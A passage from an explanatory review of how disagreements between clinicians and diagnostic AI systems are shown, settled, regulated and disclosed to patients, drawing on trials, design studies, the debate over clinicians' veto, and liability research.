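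An expert panel was more likely to rate the recorded diagnosis as appropriate when the clinician had the tool (odds ratio 1.74). Treatment failure was rare with or without the tool (about 2% of patients), which may be why better diagnoses did not change that outcome much.

The panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts and the clinicians' responses:

| Panel's view of the alert | Alerts | Clinician's response | Alerts |
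|---|---|---|---|
| Definitely or mostly safe and appropriate | 918 | Followed fully | 195 |
| Neutral | 40 | Followed partly | 573 |
| Somewhat or fully unsafe or inappropriate | 42 | Did not follow | 232 |

The panel considered 716 of the responses unjustified. Clinicians rejected only 232 alerts outright, so they had followed at least some of the advice in 484 or more of the unjustified responses. Most of those were probably among the 573 responses that followed it only partly. For instance, a clinician might order the recommended test but still prescribe the antibiotic the system advised against. Studies that record only whether a clinician accepted or rejected advice would miss these partial responses.

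Unlike the earlier rollout, the trial added no incentives to follow the alerts, which may be one reason for the many unjustified responses. Some clinicians may also have had good reasons they didn't write down. Agweyu and colleagues caution that newer models will probably reason better than GPT-4o did.

### The dispute over the veto

In the August 2026 *JAMA* essay *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla argue for removing the clinician's veto from some tasks. They argue that AI already matches or beats physicians at five tasks: gathering medical information, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment according to guidelines, and managing chronic disease. Once AI alone is consistently better than physicians alone, they expect physicians who correct it to make the results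 worse. Vinod Khosla is a venture capitalist and Neal Khosla heads a health technology company, according to EMARKETER's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions*, so both may have a financial interest in the answer.

There is some evidence that models now diagnose better than physicians. In an article for The Conversation, the physician Andrew Parsons cites an April 2026 study in which OpenAI's o1 model was right on 78% of difficult published cases and outperformed experienced doctors at diagnosing real emergency patients. Sensible Medicine's *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine* describes a study of common acute complaints that examined 199 cases in which an AI system and a physician made different recommendations. Both recommendations were acceptable in 88 of these cases. In the other 111, the physician's recommendation was worse in 71 and the AI's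 in 40. To improve on the AI's recommendations in those 111 cases, a physician would have to be at least 1.8 times as likely to overrule the AI when its recommendation was worse than the physician's as when it was better.

The Barrett's study fits the essay's prediction well, since the system was right in 85% of decisions and the endoscopists who could overrule it were right in 74%. But the system's greater accuracy doesn't guarantee this result, because a less accurate clinician can still improve on the system by overruling it selectively enough. The essay's prediction that this will become harder is better supported, because the required ratio rises steeply as the system improves. The essay also predicts that physicians will lose skill as they rely on AI, which would make them less selective in overruling it.

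In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, Ranji replies that much of the evidence for AI comes from simulated patients and measures steps such as choosing a test. He adds that doing better on these steps doesn't always help patients, and points to the Kenyan trial, in which the records improved but treatment failures did not significantly decrease. This is a fair warning about relying on accuracy scores, but the trial is weak evidence against the essay because it compared clinicians with and without AI and never let the AI act alone. A defender of the essay could even argue that patients would have benefited more if clinicians had followed the alerts.

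Another reply is that clinicians know things the system doesn't. Parsons gives the example of two 68-year-old men with the same early prostate cancer. One can't bear to leave it untreated. The other has advanced heart failure, which is a more immediate threat, so his doctor recommends monitoring the cancer. The example concerns treatment, and Parsons wrote it before the essay appeared, but the same applies to diagnosis. If the breathless patient has mentioned a week of coughing that nobody recorded, the clinician has a good reason to doubt the system's diagnosis of embolism.

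In the endoscopy videos and the written cases, clinicians had little or no such private information, so these experiments may underestimate how useful a veto is in practice. The essay lists gathering information among AI's strengths, so its position is probably that AI can ask about the cough itself. The written cases can't settle this because they already include the patient's history. A fair test would have the clinician and the system each question the patient.

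A veto might also be worth keeping to catch rare but dangerous failures, even if it lowers accuracy. Suppose that in 1,000 patients, clinicians' vetoes turn 20 right diagnoses into wrong ones, each delaying treatment by a day, but prevent two errors that would have killed the patient. Accuracy falls by 1.8 percentage points, yet most people would want the veto. Everett and colleagues recommend weighing how severe such harms are as well as how often they occur, but the studies described here mostly just count errors.

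This argument works only if clinicians catch the dangerous errors. The panel in Kenya judged 11 of the 1,000 red alerts to be fully unsafe and inappropriate, so a clinician would have to pick out about one alert in 90. The US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization recommend that clinicians review AI output before anyone acts on it. A BMJ article (2026) expresses doubt that clinicians who are already short of time can do this while also caring for patients.

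## How should a disagreement be presented and settled?

If clinicians can overrule an AI system, someone has to decide when to show them its diagnosis, in what form, and what happens if they still disagree. Many systems display their diagnosis beside the case. The alternatives differ in how much thinking they leave to the clinician and how much time they take.

### Critiquing the clinician's plan

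A critiquing system waits for the clinician to propose a diagnosis or plan, then points out risks and suggests alternatives only where it differs. An early medical example is ATTENDING, which Perry Miller of Yale University developed in the early 1980s. It reviewed an anaesthetist's plan for a patient about to have surgery and discussed the plan's risks alongside those of alternatives. In *Medical Plan-Analysis*, Miller (1983) expected this approach to have social, medical and legal advantages over programs that in effect tell physicians how to practise medicine. ATTENDING was then in experimental use for teaching trainees, so these advantages were still a prediction.

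Critiquing suits disagreements because the clinician has already named the alternative that the system must address. It also spares them from reading advice they don't need.

In an early test, Guerlain, Smith and colleagues (1995), in *The antibody identification assistant (AIDA)*, asked laboratory technologists to identify the antibodies in patients' blood in four cases. Those who used a critiquing system misdiagnosed significantly fewer cases than a control group. But the control group had no decision support, so critiquing may have worked no better than displaying the program's answer would have. The alerts in the Penda clinics in Kenya are a modern form of critiquing, and clinicians who saw them were also compared with clinicians who saw no advice.

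Critiques can also have no effect. *Effectiveness of computerized clinical decision support systems for asthma*, a systematic review, describes a year-long Dutch trial of computer reminders about prescribing. Twenty-five GPs received reminders about antibiotics and drugs for asthma and chronic lung disease, 28 received reminders about cholesterol drugs, and each group served as the other's control. The reminders had no significant effect overall. Messages against prescribing a drug sometimes influenced the GPs, but messages in favour of one did not. If the same holds for diagnosis, critiques may be more likely to dissuade a clinician from an unnecessary treatment than to make them consider another disease.

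The main drawback of critiquing is that the system needs the clinician's intended plan as input. *Critiquing* describes TraumAID, a program for the first stage of treating severe injuries. Its developers first built it to produce its own plans, then turned to critiquing as a way to influence what physicians did. In an emergency, a physician who has to enter a plan before acting on it loses time. A program that reads the record as the clinician writes it avoids most of this delay, but can comment only on what they have written so far.

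Suppose the clinician treating the breathless patient enters "pneumonia", prescribes antibiotics and plans to send the patient home. A critique could include two objections: the plan doesn't check for embolism, although the patient has a swollen calf and recently took a long flight, and the system read the chest film as clear. It could then weigh the risks of a CT scan against the risk of missing a clot. The clinician could accept the scan and still expect pneumonia, so the critique would settle the next step but not the diagnosis.

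If the clinician had already ordered the scan, a system that critiqued only plans would flag nothing, even though its own leading diagnosis was embolism. The clinician might take the lack of an objection as support for a diagnosis of pneumonia. The display therefore has to show whether the system has checked the diagnosis, the plan or both.

### Making the clinician answer first

Cognitive forcing is any design that makes people think about a case before they can rely on advice. The system may require the user's answer first, delay its advice, or give advice only on request. Unlike a critiquing system, it may show its answer even when it matches the user's.

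Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested these three versions in *To Trust or to Think*, an online experiment in which members of the public chose healthier ingredients for meals. Participants who used these versions followed wrong advice less often than those who saw the advice and an explanation immediately, but they gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance the most. A hospital that chose software based on clinicians' preferences could easily reject the design that best reduced over-reliance.

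The clinical evidence for answering first is less encouraging. In the skin study by Xu and colleagues, final accuracy was about the same whether people answered before or after seeing the system's diagnosis. The medical students in Khanna's study all committed to an answer first, but explanations of wrong advice still misled them.

Answering first could even do harm, because people who have committed to a diagnosis may defend it. Take the earlier example, in which only the system is right in 17% of cases and only the clinician is right in 12%. Suppose clinicians follow the system in 70% of the disagreements where it is right and 40% of those where it is wrong. Final accuracy is:

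68% + 17% × 0.70 + 12% × 0.60 = 87.1%

If answering first lowers both rates of following by 10 percentage points, over-reliance falls, but so does accuracy:

68% + 17% × 0.60 + 12% × 0.70 = 86.6%

A design that only makes clinicians more stubborn therefore lowers accuracy whenever the system is right in most disagreements.

Farahmandazad and Yoo (2026), in *From Confidence to Checking*, propose an experiment that might explain when this happens. They divide a clinician's response to disagreement into monitoring (judging how the diagnosis is going) and control (acting on that judgement). They expect explanations and cognitive forcing to affect different stages, but have not yet reported results.

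The clinician also has to make an extra entry for every patient, including the 71% in the example for whom the clinician and the system agree. The system can't limit the request to disagreements, because it can't detect one until the clinician has answered.

### Showing the evidence without a verdict

A system can also present its findings and leave the conclusion to the clinician. Lawton, Porter and Habli (2025), in *Avoiding the AI 'Off-Switch'*, report a study in which 21 UK hospital doctors held mock consultations with actors as patients and had to decide whether to start insulin or recommend a caesarean section. Each doctor tried three of six arrangements, one of which had no AI. The researchers wrote the AI's output in advance and made some recommendations conflict with clinical guidance.

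The doctors generally preferred the version that showed relevant facts and risk figures without a recommendation. They said the figures saved them from remembering or looking up statistics. Several felt a bare recommendation made a complicated decision look clear-cut, and some objected that it ignored the patient's wishes or an earlier traumatic birth.

To save time, another version had the AI talk to the patient and agree on a treatment, which the doctor could then approve. Every doctor who received such a case chose to see the patient anyway. In the version that also included a transcript of the AI's conversation, one doctor found the transcript too wordy to help.

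These results describe what the doctors liked when choosing treatments. Other clinicians later reviewed transcripts and rated about 90% of the consultations acceptable or better. The report doesn't break these ratings down by version, so we can't tell from it whether doctors made better decisions without a recommendation.

For the breathless patient, a display without a verdict might look like this:

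| | Embolism | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence for | Swollen calf, recent long flight | Possible shadow at the lung base (clinician's reading) |
| Evidence against | None recorded | No fever; clear film (system's reading) |
| Still to check | CT scan | Second reading of the film; any recent cough |

The table shows the clinician that the film is in dispute and prompts them to ask about the unrecorded cough. But it doesn't show how strong each item is. The two columns look about equally full, although the invented likelihood ratios used earlier gave embolism a probability of 86%. Adding those ratios would correct this without stating a diagnosis, though anyone who multiplied them could work out which diagnosis they favor.

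In *Judicial Protocols in Diagnostic AI*, Fregosi, Natali and Cabitza describe AI support that argues for two competing diagnoses. Either a single system presents both, or two systems each defend one, like opposing lawyers. Clinicians and medical students diagnose five cases with an ordinary recommendation, then five with one of these designs, and report how far each decision felt like their own. The researchers were still collecting data when they described the study. Everyone sees the ordinary recommendation first, so the effect of the new design will be hard to separate from the effect of practice.

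The design itself is also open to doubt, because the researchers deliberately make both arguments persuasive even though at least one must be wrong if the patient has only one disease. A clinician who can't check the medical claims may choose the better-written argument. If the patient has a third disease, both arguments lead the clinician away from it. And the clinician has to read two explanations for every patient, even when the system has strong evidence for one diagnosis.

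### Images for the clinician to compare

2-Factor Retrieval, the example-based display described earlier, gives the clinician a way to check the system's diagnosis. Researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles, introduced it in 2024. Their display showed each new X-ray beside four others in which physicians had confirmed the diagnosis the system suggested. The two factors are the system's retrieval of those images and the clinician's comparison of them with the new X-ray.

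*2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* tested this with 69 physicians, 25 of them radiologists. Each physician saw 12 chest X-rays, three with each of four displays, and chose from 14 possible answers for each one. The researchers picked cases so that the system was right in two thirds of them. The last column below is the average of the two reported figures, weighted in that proportion.

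| Display | Accuracy, system right | Accuracy, system wrong | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 45% | 24% | 38% |
| Prediction only | 64% | 27% | 52% |
| Prediction and heat map | 65% | 25% | 52% |
| 2-Factor Retrieval | 69% | 27% | 55% |

The paper gives 70% as the method's overall accuracy, but that figure matches only the cases the system got right. Even in those cases, retrieval was five percentage points more accurate than the prediction alone, and the 95% intervals overlap widely (57% to 81% for retrieval, 51% to 76% for the prediction alone). With every display, the physicians were less accurate than the system, which was right 67% of the time.

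The retrieved images also did not help physicians recognise wrong predictions, since physicians were as accurate in those cases with the images as with the prediction alone. Wrong predictions did not make physicians less accurate than they were without AI, but, as in the skin study, their accuracy without AI was already low. The researchers did not record physicians' diagnoses before showing the advice, so they could not identify which cases were disagreements.

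The researchers emphasise two groups that seemed to benefit more from retrieved images. Physicians with low confidence were right about 30% of the time with retrieved images and 15% with the prediction alone. When the system was right, radiologists were right about 65% of the time with retrieved images and 60% without them. The researchers give no uncertainty interval for either comparison. The radiologists gave only about 50 answers per display, so the difference between their scores is two or three answers.

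The result may be weak because every retrieved image supports the system's diagnosis. Adding examples of the physician's own diagnosis, as suggested earlier for the breathless patient, would double the number of images to examine. The study measured accuracy and confidence but reported no times, so we don't know how long it takes to examine even four images.

### A third reader

A hospital can send each disagreement to a second clinician. In the earlier example, if that clinician settled 80% of disagreements correctly, final accuracy would rise to about 91% (68% + 29% × 0.80), well above the system's 85%. But the cases on which the first clinician and the system disagree are probably harder than average. If the second clinician settled only 60% of them correctly, final accuracy would be 85.4%, hardly better than the system alone.

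The extra work for a third reader depends on how often the clinician and the system disagree. A hospital needs 290 additional readings per 1,000 patients if they disagree 29% of the time, and 33 at the 3.3% rate found for CT scans in the US embolism data. A third reader may also be unavailable at night, and never sees the cases in which the clinician and the system make the same mistake.

Arbitration can reproduce the bias it is supposed to correct. In the Swedish mammography trial, women were recalled after discussion three times as often when one radiologist had flagged them as when only the AI had. One remedy would be to hide the source of each opinion. For the breathless patient, a radiologist could check the film for a shadow without knowing whether the clinician or the system had reported one.

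### Does the system's dissent count as a second opinion?

If a colleague had suggested embolism, the clinician would be expected to consider it. *I'm afraid I can't let you do that, Doctor* (Kempt, Heilinger and Nagel, 2022) examines whether a system's disagreement deserves the same response. The paper defines a conflict as any mismatch between a physician's diagnosis and a system's, and illustrates three kinds with breast cancer patients.

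In one case, the physician has copied the patient's treatment history incorrectly, which is a mistake. In another, the system misreads the images and reports late-stage cancer in a patient with no complaints, which is a malfunction. In both, the answer is to side with whichever of the two has not made the error. In the third case, the physician finds no cancer, the system finds an early one, and the evidence allows either conclusion. Only this third case is a disagreement in their sense. They call it meaningful if the physician can understand how the system might have reached its diagnosis from the evidence.

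Kempt and colleagues worry that if every conflict between a physician and an AI system were treated as a disagreement, physicians would have to justify themselves against outputs that might rest on a meaningless pattern. Physicians might also stop proposing rare diseases, where the risk of being wrong is greatest, or wait for the system's answer and agree with it. Kempt and colleagues therefore give the physician the final decision, including a "prerogative to be wrong", because a system can't take responsibility.

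This prerogative doesn't allow a physician to ignore the system. If the system's diagnosis is reasonable, they argue, rejecting it without adequate reasons is as problematic as rejecting a colleague's second opinion without adequate reasons. The physician must then justify the rejection, because being responsible for the patient carries an ethical duty to consider the available evidence. This duty doesn't imply that the system knows more than the physician.

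By this standard, "I can see a shadow at the base of the lung" is an adequate reason to doubt the diagnosis of embolism. The endoscopists who overruled a system because its output "did not feel right" would not have met the standard. If they had been required to give reasons, they might have looked again, or they might only have learned to write down reasons that sounded better.

The physician usually can't tell which kind of conflict this is, because identifying a malfunction requires knowing that the system is wrong, and that is what the disagreement is about. The duty to give reasons therefore has to apply before anyone has classified the conflict.

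One can also object to requiring that the physician understand how the system reached its diagnosis. Doctors act on laboratory tests whose chemistry they couldn't explain, because they know how often the tests are right. An unexplained diagnosis from a system that is right in 59% of disagreements is also evidence. Conversely, a language model can give an understandable reason that had nothing to do with its output. Kempt and colleagues partly accept the comparison with tests, allowing that a surprising result can count as a meaningful disagreement if the physician deliberately asked the system to analyse evidence that people can't assess.

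The comparison with a colleague is weaker in other respects, because a colleague can examine the patient, ask about a cough and share responsibility for the advice. Lawton and colleagues recommend that hospitals not treat AI as a senior colleague, and that they explicitly tell clinicians they are not expected to defer to it. Clinicians could still have a duty to consider the AI's diagnosis. But Lawton and colleagues see having to justify overruling it as a burden in itself, and as one reason for systems to offer no recommendation at all.

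### What the law requires

In the United States, a clinician's ability to check a recommendation helps determine whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates the software as a medical device. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, decision-support software is exempt only if it is for health professionals, doesn't analyse medical images or signals, and lets professionals independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't have to rely primarily on the recommendations themselves. In January 2026, the FDA revised its guidance to say that it doesn't intend to enforce device requirements on software that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software otherwise qualifies for the exemption.

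A system that reads the breathless patient's chest film is therefore a device, however well it explains its output. A program that used only findings the clinician entered and displayed its likelihood ratios would have a stronger case for exemption. The test is whether the clinician can review the basis for the advice. A program could pass it without helping clinicians catch more errors, and the experiments on explanations give little reason to assume that such review helps.

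Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk systems to design them so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse their output. Many diagnostic systems are high-risk because they are medical devices. The National Law Review (2026), in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, reports that an amending law has postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices.

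Patients may have less right to an explanation than they expect. *The Right to Understand in Health Care AI* (Ankolekar, 2026) describes the Act as giving them legal grounds to seek one for recommendations that AI has shaped. But the right in Article 86 covers only the uses listed in the Act, which include systems for triaging emergency patients but not diagnostic software in general.

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, offers safeguards for decisions based solely on automated processing, including information about the logic involved. Ankolekar points out that a clinician normally makes the final decision, so it isn't solely automated, and the human oversight meant to protect patients can weaken their claim to an explanation. She notes that neither law specifies what a meaningful explanation must contain. She suggests that patients need to know what the system recommends, how confident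 it is, where it performs poorly and what the alternatives are.

### Who gets blamed

Clinicians may also follow an AI system because they fear being sued. *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues, *NEJM AI*, 2025) tested how potential jurors would react. Members of the US public read about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. Participants were more likely to side with the patient if an AI system had detected the abnormality than if it had missed it too. Telling them the system's error rates made them more lenient towards the radiologist.

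Those participants judged the case from a written summary, without hearing lawyers or talking with other jurors. The direction of the effect is still concerning, because the cases that lead to lawsuits tend to be those in which overruling the system was wrong. In the Swedish trial, about 99 of every 100 mammograms flagged only by the AI led to no cancer diagnosis at that screening. A jury would hear about the woman whose cancer the radiologists dismissed, but not about the others they spared from further tests. To avoid lawsuits, a radiologist might reasonably recall every woman the AI flagged.

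In the UK study, all 21 doctors thought they would be liable if a patient was harmed after they used the AI. Lawton and colleagues say this is probably correct under current law. They argue that British product liability law, which derives from a 1985 European directive, is hard to apply to AI, so a doctor could absorb blame that the developer ought to share. They call such a doctor a "liability sink". If the doctor rejects a recommendation and the patient is harmed, the rejection is an obvious subject for cross-examination.

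Following the system may not protect the doctor either. In one obstetric case, a scar from an earlier caesarean made a vaginal birth unsafe for the patient, and the AI's advice conflicted with clinical guidance. The doctor said that a panel of experts would conclude she had been put off by the output, and that "it would be my fault".

Until the law changes, Lawton and colleagues want hospitals to avoid systems that make recommendations, unless the developer agrees to share the losses. This would protect doctors from having to explain why they overruled a machine. It would also deprive patients of recommendations that would have corrected a doctor's mistake, and the study has no data on how many such recommendations there would be.

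### Telling the patient

In the UK mock consultations, the actors playing patients reported that the doctor had not told them about the AI in 41 of 53 cases. Most said they didn't mind, though a few wondered what else they hadn't been told. Lawton and colleagues would leave disclosure largely up to the clinician, partly because learning of a disagreement could worry the patient.

*AI disagreement may shake patient trust in doctors* (Tutella, 2026) reports an experiment led by researchers at Penn State that supports this concern. In it, 135 US adults discussed everyday stress with "Dr. Alex", who concluded that cognitive behavioural therapy would suit them. Dr. Alex then offered a second opinion from an AI assistant, which either agreed or disagreed. Participants found the doctor's recommendation more credible when the AI agreed. When it disagreed, they saw more medical uncertainty and thought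 the doctor lazier. The effect on uncertainty was especially strong among people who believed that machines are more accurate and objective than humans.

Dr. Alex was a chatbot playing a doctor, and the effects appeared only among participants who found it relatively human-like. The disagreement was also about whether a therapy was suitable, not about a dangerous disease. Patients might react differently to a doctor they know, who has examined them and can answer questions about the other opinion.

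Greater uncertainty can be the correct response to a disagreement, so it isn't necessarily a harm. In the earlier example, the clinician's diagnosis is right 96% of the time when the system agrees (68 of 71 cases) and 41% of the time when it disagrees (12 of 29). A patient who felt equally sure in both situations would be misinformed. The impression of laziness isn't justified in the same way, since asking for a second opinion takes extra effort.

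The researchers suggest that doctors explain why the system might disagree, for example because its training data included few patients like this one. They also suggest a vaguer approach, saying only that a tool has highlighted some points worth exploring. The press release reports no test of either approach. With the breathless patient, the clinician could say that the film may show an infection, but the swollen calf and the flight make a clot possible, and a scan can check for one. This tells the patient about the uncertainty and what the clinician is doing about it. The clinician would still have to decide whether to mention that a computer raised the possibility of a clot.
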